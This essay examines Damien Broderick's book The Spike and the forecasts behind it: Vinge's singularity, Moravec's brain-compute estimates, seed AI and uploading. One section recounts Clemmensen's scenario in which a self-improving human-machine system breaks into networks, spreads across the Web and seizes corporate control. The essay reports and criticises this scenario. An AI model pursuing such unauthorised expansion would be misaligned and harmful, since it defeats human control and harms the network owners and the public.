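# Damien Broderick's The Spike on artificial intelligence, uploading and superhuman minds

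## What was The Spike, and what did Broderick mean by the word?

*The Spike* is a popular science book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick. It is about the possibility that computing, biology and engineering will change human life so fast during the twenty-first century that nobody today can usefully describe what follows. Broderick calls this upheaval "the Spike" because it would look like a steeply rising curve on a graph of change over time. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had already called it the technological singularity, the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and older ways of predicting the future fail. Readers often credit Broderick with the first book on the idea.

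### The book and its first readers

Broderick (1944–2025) came to the subject from literature. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Broderick, Damien*, he held a doctorate in the semiotics of fiction, science and science fiction, and he published novels, stories and criticism from the 1960s onward. Black Gate's obituary, *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), lists four Ditmar and three Aurealis awards, the main Australian prizes for science fiction, and suggests that he coined the phrase "virtual reality" in a 1982 novel. He also belonged to the Extropian mailing list, an internet discussion group for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

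Reed published the first edition in Melbourne in 1997, with the subtitle *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. Tor brought out a revised edition in New York in 2001 as *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*, which is a good deal tamer. AustLit's *The Spike*, a library record, adds a German translation of 2003 whose title promises a book about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects atom by atom with tiny machines. (Broderick's own word for this is "minting".)

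Broderick credited the central idea to Vinge. In a mailing-list message, *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) explained that he had only wanted a "media-memorable synonym" for Vinge's term. He had set out to gather ideas already circulating among enthusiasts and present them to the general public. In *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*, Broderick (2001) passed on a review in which the novelist Norman Spinrad agreed that he had taken the idea from Vinge "with generous acknowledgment". Spinrad wrongly credited Vinge with the word "Spike" as well, and thought that a little cult was forming around him.

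Broderick (1997), in *THE SPIKE reviewed*, reported that he had many good radio interviews about the book but that surprisingly few Australian newspapers or magazines reviewed it. He called two of the reviews "venomous and patronising" and answered both in print with some sarcasm. One was by a former chairman of the Commission for the Future, a publicly funded think-tank. A former politician then reviewed the book more kindly in the Melbourne *Age*. Because this is Broderick's own account of his critics, it is better evidence of how few reviews there were than of whether the hostile ones were fair.

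People on the mailing list were warmer. Clark (1997), in *The Spike*, called the book the best popular account of nanotechnology since Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986). Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essay on the singularity Broderick had condensed from forty pages to about six, was friendly but more critical. Yudkowsky (1997), in *Review of "The Spike"*, judged the book "Wrong, but interesting and informative", which he thought was the best anyone could manage on such a topic. He also complained that Broderick kept pretending to be shocked by ideas he had plainly been reading about for years.

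### Vinge's essay

The book starts from a short essay that Vinge first gave as a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon cause a change comparable to the rise of human life by producing minds more intelligent than people. A mind that far exceeds the best human ones is usually called a superintelligence.

Vinge saw four routes to it. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for making people smarter with machines, and he suspected that this was easier than building a separate artificial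 mind.

Three of the four routes depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. People often call this trend Moore's law, after the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Based on the trend, Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

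Vinge based his case for the first superhuman mind on hardware progress. For what would happen next, he drew on the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument doesn't depend on that date, but it does assume that each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problem.

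Vinge supported the assumption with an analogy. Natural selection can only test an invention by letting animals live or die with it. Humans run the test in their heads, thousands of times faster, and a mind that ran such simulations faster still would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals. He insisted that superhuman intelligence was essential. Without it, new technology would pile up without being properly absorbed, and progress would then level off because human designers could not keep up with the complexity of their own machines.

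### How steep is the curve?

Broderick agreed with Vinge about what would cause the singularity but expected it later. In a passage from the 1997 edition that he posted to a mailing list (Broderick 1997, *STINE*), he describes the singularity as "curving up there in the mid-twenty-first century". The 2001 edition's opening chapter, *The Headlong Rush of Time*, places it between 2030 and 2100.

The two men also differed over the mathematical image of a singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is often a point where some quantity becomes infinite. On a graph, the curve then climbs towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, and never crosses it. In a 1998 reply to Broderick and other commentators, Vinge said he did not claim that anything becomes infinite, and that the word's false suggestion of this was probably its greatest weakness. He had chosen it by analogy with physics, for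 a place where a simple smooth model breaks down and a more complicated one has to replace it.

Broderick's language is more literal. In *The Headlong Rush of Time* he wrote that the trajectory of progress "quickly roars straight up". But the curve he described a few lines earlier is a plain exponential, which never becomes vertical. He noted that each doubling takes the same time as the one before. Ten doublings multiply the starting value about a thousandfold, but the step from 1,000 to 2,000 still takes as long as the step from one to two.

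An exponential curve never becomes vertical, because its height and slope are finite at every date. It also has no particular point where it turns upward. Any stretch of ten doublings looks the same as any other once the vertical axis is rescaled, so the position of the apparent corner depends on where the chart ends.

The curve can become vertical only if the doublings speed up. If the first takes 18 months, a common figure for Moore's law, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times are 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 36 months, however many doublings there are.

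| Doublings completed | Multiple of the starting value | Months, if every doubling takes 18 | Months, if each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 27 |
| 3 | 8 | 54 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 90 | 34.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 | 35.96 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 360 | 36, less about a minute and a half |

A smooth curve through the last column has the formula 36/(36 − t), where t is the time in months. The denominator is zero at t = 36, which is where the vertical asymptote lies. Sandberg (2009), in a later survey of the field, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the general rule for growth whose speed is proportional to the current level raised to some power. If the power is one, growth is exponential and the level always stays finite, but if the power is greater than one, as in the example above, where it is two, the level reaches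 infinity at a definite date.

Good's feedback loop is the obvious candidate for what could shorten the doublings, and Broderick relied on it. In the 2001 edition, he describes a human-level machine that takes charge of its own development and becomes superhuman in a historical instant (Broderick, 2001, *Excerpts from The Spike*). But such acceleration need not produce an asymptote. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies patterns of growth that outrun every exponential and still remain finite at every date. It also shows that growth becomes truly vertical only if the time for one trip round the loop shrinks towards zero. In the example, the twentieth round of designing, building and testing would have to fit into a minute and a half. Some delay that cannot shrink further would presumably break the pattern well before then, though perhaps only after an enormous rise.

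Broderick quoted one enthusiast, the systems expert Dan Clemmensen, who expected progress to go from exponential to "hyper-exponential". Clemmensen denied that this was a mathematical singularity, but said that nobody would notice the difference in practice. That seems the most defensible reading of "straight up".

Broderick also drew on the S-curve, which starts like an exponential, is steepest in the middle, and flattens as a technology nears its limits. He reported a 1995 talk in which Vinge conceded that every individual technology follows such a curve, but argued that overall progress continues because a new one takes over as the old one fades. Broderick adopted this argument, which answers the objection that exponential growth always runs out, as long as new technologies keep arriving. If each technology multiplies performance tenfold and lasts ten years, the combined curve is an ordinary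 exponential. It approaches a vertical only if each technology also runs its course faster than the last, and Broderick relied on machines that design machines to provide that acceleration.

Broderick knew how badly trend curves can mislead. In *STINE*, he makes fun of G. Harry Stine, who in 1961 extended some historical trends and concluded that vehicles would reach near-infinite speed by 1982, and that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the sun generates. Broderick called the curves "totally bogus". He observed that runners break records every year, but nobody expects them to run a mile in a tenth of a second. He then turned to his own curve with a "perhaps not".

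In 2001, Broderick cited the growth of the largest known prime number as evidence that the acceleration was speeding up. The record prime had 909,525 digits in January 1998 and more than two million in June 1999. Following an engineer named Greg Jones, Broderick calculated that this equals doubling the number itself every eleven seconds for sixteen months. His conclusion depended on plotting the number's value rather than its length, which had only a little more than doubled and which determines how hard a computer has to work. The search had also pooled volunteers' computers across the internet, so it was a poor test of chips.

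Vinge imagined a world in which the usefulness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so exponential growth in hardware would yield only linear progress. He offered this as a scenario to watch for and did not claim that it was true. Broderick rated the curve of science towards a singularity at five on a ten-point scale of "bogosity", on which cold fusion scored about nine.

### Wall, bend or transformation

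In 1998 a correspondent on the mailing list used "spike" for an instantaneous leap and "swell" for a change that is fast by historical standards but takes time. Broderick objected to this use of his word, because he did not think the rupture would happen literally overnight, or even within a year, though he added that nobody could know in advance. His key postulate was "just that exponential change creates a wall or horizon". He said we cannot tell from here whether the wall rises gradually or straight up, and that it will recede as we approach, as all horizons do.

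A receding horizon fits plain exponential growth but not an asymptote. Suppose, for illustration, that a good forecaster can see three doublings ahead. If every doubling takes 18 months, the forecaster can always see 54 months ahead, and the horizon retreats exactly as fast as the forecaster advances. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the view is 31.5 months at the start and less than one month after the fifth doubling, and the curve reaches its asymptote at month 36. So Broderick was describing a different future in this message than when he wrote "straight up". In the message, people keep adjusting to a world they can see only a little way into, whereas "straight up" implies that the curve becomes vertical at a particular date.

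He did have the vocabulary to separate them. From the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg, later the author of the survey above, he took three senses of "singularity":

- **Transcension:** people change into something more than human and unknowable, by augmentation or by uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind on a computer.
- **Inflexion Point:** the middle of one very large S-curve, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow.
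- **Prediction Horizon:** the date beyond which people today cannot foresee or understand much of what happens.

The distinction was already in the 1997 edition, since Yudkowsky praised it that August. He called the last one the "Event Horizon" and said he favored Transcension. None of the three meanings requires anything to become infinite. Sandberg later expanded the list to nine meanings, including infinite progress, which he noted few people, if any, found plausible.

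Broderick relied on the Prediction Horizon sense of the singularity, both in the 1998 message and in *The Headlong Rush of Time*, which describes it as "a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies". This was a cautious choice, since a horizon can exist whether the curve is vertical or only steep. It was also awkward, because he was writing a whole book about what lay beyond that horizon. Yudkowsky objected that Broderick was still trying to describe life after the singularity in human terms. He considered this a waste of time and thought people should work out how to get there and leave the rest to their future selves.

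The economist Robin Hanson made the opposite complaint, saying that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge partly agreed. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found it increasingly plausible that a superhuman mind might be a fairly recognisable self with extraordinarily good intuition. He also thought that if the change came slowly, speculating about such minds would be "a matter of life and death".

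## Why did he expect machines to match the human brain, and when?

Good's feedback loop cannot start until someone builds a machine roughly as capable as the people who design machines, so any date for the Spike depends on when that happens. To estimate when, Broderick relied on Vinge and on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec had been trying since the early 1970s to work out how much computing power it would take to match a human brain.

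### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understand it better than most of the brain, and roboticists had written programs that do a similar job. The calculation goes like this:

1. A million nerve fibers leave the retina. Each one reports on edges or movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second.
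2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to produce one such report. A million reports, at 100 instructions each, ten times a second, come to a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it should be worth about 100 million MIPS.

The instruction count comes from real programs, but the scaling from retina to brain is much less certain, because it assumes that every cubic centimeter of brain does as much computing as the same volume of retina. If Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons instead, the result would have been one million MIPS, since by his figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. The ratio of volumes is also imprecise. He described a retina less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick.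 A full square centimeter of that thickness would make the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, only 30,000 times as large.

His estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not for simulations of individual neurons. His total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to imitate a cell that can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in that second. Roboticists had efficient group-level programs for the retina, but not for most of the brain.

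Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position. At chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain's power to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the near-even match as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain estimate had been ten times lower, an efficiency of one third would have fitted the result just as well. The match is therefore evidence against a brain much weaker than Deep Blue, but does little else to narrow the estimate.

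### How the date moves

The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the target, 100 million MIPS. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when real people cost so much less. He focused instead on when that much computing power would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

He gave 500 MIPS as the power available to a single AI program in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or about 17.6 doublings. Moravec reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The table projects each rate forward from 1998, for his estimate and for estimates ten times lower and higher.

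| Power needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million MIPS | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 100 million MIPS | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 1 billion MIPS | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |

"The 2020s" fits a doubling every 18 months. He thought the current rate was a doubling every 12 months, and on that rate he should have said 2016. The table also shows why a crude method can still give a reasonable date. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only three to seven years, though choosing a doubling time of 24 months instead of 12 moves it by about 17.

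In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his own estimate rose from one million MIPS in the 1970s to 10 million in the 1980s and 100 million in the 1990s. But from the 1980s onward his date for an affordable machine stayed close to 2030, because the price of computing was falling faster than he had assumed.

### What Broderick could have read in 1997

The 1998 paper came too late for the first edition of *The Spike*, but Moravec had already made the argument a decade earlier in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) used the same figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina. He multiplied this by 10,000, a compromise between the ratio of neurons and the ratio of volumes, to get 10 million MIPS for the brain. (In 2004 he remembered scaling by neuron count, but that alone would have given a tenth as much.) The computing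 power a dollar could buy was growing a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubling every two years. At that rate he expected a supercomputer to match the brain around 2010 and a personal computer to do so around 2028.

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, used the trend to predict when robots would reach successive levels of ability. Robots with the brainpower of a reptile would arrive in 2000–2010, those with the brainpower of a small mammal in 2010–2020, and those with the brainpower of a primate in 2020–2030. Robots with the general competence of a person would follow in 2030–2040, running on 30 million MIPS.

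Vinge's dates also depend on Moravec's work. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the symposium text of his essay, Vinge cited *Mind Children* for the hardware trend behind his range of 2005 to 2030. He also described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, almost the same as Vinge's range. Broderick's two main authorities therefore relied on a single hardware forecast, and if Moravec had misread the trend, Vinge's dates would have been wrong too.

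Workshop participants disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, which could leave machines short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or fifty years at 18 months each.

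Broderick reported a milder version of this dispute in the 2001 edition. He wrote that if the brain does its processing inside individual cells, matching it would take a million times as much computing power. That adds twenty doublings, or thirty years at 18 months each, and would delay Vinge's range to 2035–2060. The 1997 edition's mid-century date for the singularity falls within that range, though Broderick may have had other reasons for choosing it.

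### Broderick's doubts

In the 2001 edition, Broderick warned that trends become less reliable the further anyone projects them, and called extending a curve "nothing but guesswork and faith". He also worried that the exponential shape of these curves might be an artifact, since an exponential is the next simplest curve to try after a straight line, and people who want a smooth curve tend to find one.

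I think the worry about extrapolation is the stronger of the two. Moravec had plotted about 150 machines built since 1900, and the trend bent upward on a scale where exponential growth would be a straight line. It is hard to explain that by a careless choice of curve, but it doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue for the next thirty years. Moravec answered that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers had published detailed reasons why chips would soon stop improving, when laboratories already had most of the solutions.

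Broderick gave the march towards superintelligence five out of ten for "bogosity", at least "for the moment". On the same scale, he gave zero to evolution and quantum theory and ten to the flat Earth. He also gave five to parapsychology and to the near-term prospects of nanotechnology, explaining that he was agnostic about both.

His main evidence that computing was still on course was the record for the largest known prime number. The jump in 1998–99 is weak evidence, for the reasons given earlier, but he also gave a better, longer series. The record was 79 digits in 1951, and in 1996 Cray Research found a prime with 378,632 digits. The usual tests for such numbers take about as many steps as the number has binary digits, and each step multiplies numbers of that length, so the work grows at least with the square of the length. On that basis, the work of testing one candidate grew about 23-million-fold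 in 45 years, doubling every 22 months, which is close to Moore's law.

The same calculation for January 1998 to June 1999 gives a doubling about every seven months, although chips had not begun improving three times as fast. The volunteers' computers helped, and luck presumably did too, since primes are irregularly spaced.

Broderick kept some of his skepticism in his 2012 paper "Terrible Angels", which is quoted in a forum post, *Damien Broderick paper*. There he returned to G. Harry Stine, who had forecast near-infinite speeds by 1982. When Broderick asked him in 1996 for a current assessment, Stine did not address the failed projections and replied that science fiction was "STILL too conservative". In the same paper, Broderick still put the singularity as a question ("What if...") and pictured it as a series of S-curves, each replacing the last.

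### Could the hardware be beside the point?

The mathematician Roger Penrose held that true intelligence requires consciousness, and that consciousness depends on physics nobody has yet worked out. He thought this physics lets living neurons do calculations beyond any ordinary computer. If he is right, an ordinary computer can't match the human brain, however many MIPS it has.

Broderick relayed Vinge's reply to Penrose from a 1995 talk. Vinge argued that Penrose doesn't claim anything mystical happens in neurons, so engineers could in time learn to reproduce what neurons do, perhaps some decades later than planned. This counters the claim that machines can never think, but it leaves the predicted dates unsupported, because there is no trend line for a technology that nobody has invented. Vinge had conceded more in 1993. He wrote that if Penrose was right, or if the philosopher John Searle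 was right to deny that running a program amounts to understanding, "we might never see a Singularity", and hardware progress itself would level off.

Progress might also stall once machines reach the human level. Faster chips would make such a machine think faster, but Vinge distinguished speed from depth. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Human-level machines would still change a great deal, since one running a hundred times faster than a human mind could do a century's thinking in a year. But Moore's law alone wouldn't produce a mind capable of deeper thought than ours, and Broderick needed a further argument for expecting one "in (historically speaking) the blink of an eye".

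### The forecasts side by side

Broderick's 2001 edition includes bolder dates than his own. Dan Clemmensen expected a superintelligence to emerge from the internet before May 2006. Vinge told his 1995 audience, with a smile, about a "2014 Club" that had picked the exact day. A 1996 US Air Force study was more cautious. It consulted about two thousand people over the internet and produced six scenarios for 2025. None of them involved a truly discontinuous technology, and Broderick thought even the most futuristic one rather timid.

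Two later forecasts can be compared with Broderick's, though they came too late to influence the 1997 edition. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also extrapolated largely from hardware, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Moravec, in the magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, expected robot brains to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after the hardware became cheap.

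| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen | Superintelligence based on the internet | Before May 2006 |
| The "2014 Club" | Singularity | May 13, 2014 |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Moravec | Brain-equivalent computer for $1,000 | 2020s |
| Moravec | Robots with general human competence | 2030–2040 |
| Moravec | Robot brains start to rival people | By 2050 |
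| Kurzweil | Machine passes the Turing test (conversing like a human) | By 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | About 2045 |
| Broderick, 1997 edition | Singularity | Mid-twenty-first century |
| Broderick, 2001 edition | Singularity | 2030–2100 |

Much of the spread in the table comes from these people forecasting different things. A cheap computer, a competent robot and a singularity could easily arrive decades apart.

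Clemmensen also argued that it is illogical to name a date ten years ahead, because most of the necessary progress happens in the final year. Broderick called the 2006 date "preposterous" but found this argument persuasive. The argument holds only if growth is very fast. If capacity doubles every 18 months, the last year contributes about 37 percent of the total, and it contributes half only when the doubling time falls to 12 months. Even when most of the growth comes late, it can still be predicted if the doubling time is steady.

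### Compared with December 2026

Clemmensen and the 2014 Club were wrong. Vinge's window is still open, and some current forecasters' dates fall inside it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

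If they are right, Broderick's dates were too late, and so were Moravec's dates for robots with human competence. This is still a forecast, and the group revised it recently. Before the update, its most bullish member gave a 50 percent chance of such a researcher before 2029. But the evidence is much more direct than a count of retinal cells. The group relied on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

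Moravec's forecast for processing speed has held up very well. The Nvidia RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, does about 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations per second. If each operation counts as an instruction, that is 100 million MIPS for roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998, speed has doubled about every 18 months. This comparison slightly overstates what the money buys, because the card reaches that speed only on work that splits into thousands of similar pieces, and it needs a computer to run in.

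Moravec's forecast for memory was much less accurate. He thought a brain-equivalent machine would need one megabyte for every MIPS, or 100 million megabytes, and expected computers to keep to that ratio as they had in the past. The card has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of that amount.

Moravec was also wrong about who would pay. In 1974 he imagined building an intelligent machine through a project on the scale of the Apollo program, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he had given up on that, and came to assume that AI would have to wait for cheap computers. Instead, developers now train AI on enormous machines. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, reported that the US Department of Energy's planned Solstice system will have 100,000 Nvidia processors. By Moravec's measure, each has roughly the computing power of a human brain, so the hardware constraint he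 worried about had mostly gone before his $1,000 machine arrived.

The larger gap in the hardware forecast was software. Vinge had said in 1993 that writing it would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later made the same point against Kurzweil. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that the software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and that the necessary understanding was unlikely by 2045.

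Developers have since made great progress without that understanding by training neural networks on huge amounts of data. Moravec foresaw part of this. In 1998 he expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, to learn from big training sets and pass the results to any number of cheaper machines. He was less accurate about which programs would benefit. In 1989 he thought the fastest progress would come from robots that must see and move in the real world, and wrote that neural networks were best at simple learning tasks of the kind slugs can manage.

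## How would machines or uploaded people become superhuman?

Broderick considered several ways minds might become superhuman: a program that rewrites itself, a programmer working with the whole internet, an improved brain, and a person copied into a computer.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Broderick took the argument for self-improving software in the later version of the book from Yudkowsky. He used it in "Tearing Toward the Spike", a paper he gave in 2000, which KurzweilAI.net described as an abbreviated version of the 2001 edition's last chapter. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" as a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time for the next redesign, until it exceeds human ability.

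The argument depends on a program's ability to read its own code, change a copy, test the copy and keep whichever version works better. People cannot look up how their own neurons store a memory, let alone edit those neurons. A program needs no new hardware to revise itself this way, so the pace depends mainly on how well it rewrites software. Broderick therefore doubted forecasts that left decades between human-level AI and the Spike.

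In the same paper, though, he thought an abrupt leap from the machines of the day was unlikely. The two judgments are compatible if progress is slow up to the human level and fast after it. But a seed AI begins below the human level, so Yudkowsky's loop could start with a machine that doesn't look impressive. Broderick seems to have accepted the reasoning about what follows human-level AI, but not that the runaway might begin earlier.

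The advantage over brains is also smaller for today's neural networks. A network can have access to all its billions of numerical weights, but nobody wrote them, and reading them doesn't explain how the network works.

In *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, Hanson (1996) had already questioned whether smarter designers would speed up progress so much. He accepted that computing capacity would probably go on doubling every 18 months. But he argued that if this rate depended heavily on the number of researchers, companies would hire many more of them, and if it depended on their intelligence, companies would pay more for the most intelligent ones. He thought good ideas were plentiful and the main expense was the tedious work of trying them out. He expected AIs and uploaded people to raise the growth rate, but not to cause sudden runaway growth.

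This is reasonable evidence about the value of a slightly cleverer engineer. It is weaker evidence about a machine that can also do the drudgery, at least for software, where much of the testing is done on computers. For chips, someone still has to build the factory. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. That looks more like Hanson's faster growth than a runaway, although a runaway would presumably also pass through a twofold speed-up.

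### One programmer and the internet

Dan Clemmensen thought nobody needed to build a complete artificial mind first. He set out the idea in a 1996 essay that he later believed he had lost, until Broderick (2002) reposted a saved copy in *Paths to the Singularity*. In Clemmensen's scheme, a person supplies the goals, pattern recognition and decisions, while a computer supplies memory, calculation and a display. The computer turns its data into a moving picture, much like the video game Doom, and the person steers with a joystick and a microphone. Clemmensen called the pair intelligent in a narrow sense, meaning it could design and build better hardware and software.

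In the 2001 edition, Broderick quotes Clemmensen's story of how someone might become superhuman. At 2 a.m. a student, probably at MIT, connects a decision-support program to a knowledge base and a graphics system. He first tests the system by having it improve itself, then uses it to optimize the operating system and his hacking program, and takes over the workstations in his dormitory. At about 4 a.m. he breaks into the campus network. By 6 a.m. he is running on the whole Web, and by the end of the trading day he has a controlling interest in several companies on the New York Stock Exchange. In the essay, the student and his system then order new machine tools from such companies. Clemmensen thought a human-level intelligence could manage that stage within three weeks, and that no one could predict what came next.

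Broderick commented that this seemed less like a superintelligence than "a perfectly ordinary person with a powerful tool". The person would also slow the process down. Suppose human decisions take up a tenth of the time in each round of redesign. Even if the computer did its share instantly, the pair could work at most ten times faster until the computer could do without the person. The pair could also make a large gain by taking over every computer on the internet, but only once.

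Hanson called the scenario "wishful thinking", because computers had been joining the internet for years without any conspicuous takeoff. Other critics said firewalls would keep the student out. Broderick replied that the right mix of people, knowledge and software might still come together someday, "perhaps tomorrow". That may be true, but by this reasoning no number of uneventful years could count against the idea. Hanson's observation wasn't decisive either, since Clemmensen was waiting for a particular piece of software and had never claimed that connections alone would be enough.

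### Improving the brain

Broderick reported that Vinge thought the merging of people with the internet was moving faster than any other route to the singularity. Clemmensen was less hopeful about wiring computers directly into brains. He said implants would help only if the brain has untapped potential that a better connection could release, which he considered unproven. He also couldn't see how genetic engineering would quickly produce much more intelligent people.

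Yudkowsky (1996) made a more drastic proposal in *Algernon's Law*, an essay he revised in 1999. He argued that any simple change that greatly raised human intelligence must have a drawback, because otherwise it would probably have evolved already. (Algernon is the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon".) He proposed accepting the drawback. He guessed that particular emotions evolved to trigger particular mental abilities, so surgeons would implant a stimulator in the part of the brain that produces the emotion for the chosen ability. With constant use, that ability would take over neurons from others, producing a "Specialist" who was brilliant at one kind of thinking and worse at the rest. He suggested trying this on chimpanzees for a year and then on children ("Wire up the kids").

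Broderick was horrified and said so in the 1997 edition, according to Yudkowsky's review. In response, Yudkowsky spent "a frantic day" writing an essay on the ethics of such engineering.

Yudkowsky's conditions for the procedure are hard to reconcile. He wanted informed consent from the subject, not the parents. But he also wrote, in *Re: Neurohacking* (1999), that the procedure has to start with a child, "ideally an infant", and an infant cannot consent.

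Yudkowsky hoped that Specialists would widen the range of problems humanity could solve and so help bring about the singularity, though even a successful Specialist would not be a superintelligence. He doubted they could help much before the age of about 11, which makes this a slow route. In *The Plan to Singularity* he named AI as the best candidate instead.

### From brain to computer

Uploading starts with a mind that already works, so nobody has to invent one. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a detailed account of how it might be done in a collection that Broderick co-edited. Based on Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, the process has three steps:

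1. Scan the brain finely enough to record its neurons and their connections. One method is to freeze the brain and analyze it layer by layer, which destroys it.
2. Run a computer model in which every simulated neuron responds to its inputs just as the original did.
3. Connect the model to artificial eyes, ears and limbs, or to a virtual world.

For the first step, Broderick had in mind medical nanotechnology that would map the brain synapse by synapse. In 2000 he guessed that if uploading needs both this kind of nanotechnology and human-level AI, it would arrive in 2040 or 2050, since people would have to wait until both were fairly stable. *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick, 2004) repeated the guess. On that schedule AI would reach the human level before anyone uploaded, so uploading could add to a Spike but would probably not start one.

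A new upload is the same mind as before, perhaps running faster, so it isn't superhuman. But unlike a biological mind, it is software that people can copy cheaply, and Hanson worked out what this might do to wages. Suppose, for illustration, that an upload costs $5,000 a year to run and can earn $50,000. People will keep making copies as long as there is a profit. But the copies compete for the same work, so wages fall until a typical copy earns little more than its computer costs. Hanson called this an income near "subsistence" level. Cheaper computers would let wages fall further.

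Hanson thought that uploads who limited their copying might turn a modest nest egg into "fabulous wealth" and leave it to a few descendants. His main prediction doesn't depend on everyone copying themselves freely, because a few enthusiasts could fill the labor market if governments let them.

Broderick thought that in such a rapid explosion the early adopters would take most of the available computing power. He questioned whether uploads would remain separate people with continuous lives. They might change themselves more easily than we can and link directly with other uploads and with AIs, which looked to Broderick like "a recipe for a Spike".

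He described this as rewriting their source code, which makes it sound too easy. A scan would map billions of neurons without showing what they do, so an upload would have about as much trouble understanding itself as a neural network would have understanding its own weights. It would still have one great advantage over a surgeon's patient, because it could try each change on a copy first. But each failed experiment would produce a damaged person, which is much of why Yudkowsky's proposal about children was so troubling.

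Vinge had explored merging in a 1996 essay for a British science fiction convention, comparing future minds to bacteria, which exchange genes across very different types, and to companies, which can change size while preserving most of what they know. Such minds might combine to work on a very hard problem and then split into smaller minds, some perhaps no larger than a human one. Hanson's calculation would need revising in such a world, because it depends on being able to count the copies and tell which income belongs to which.

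### Would the copy be the same person?

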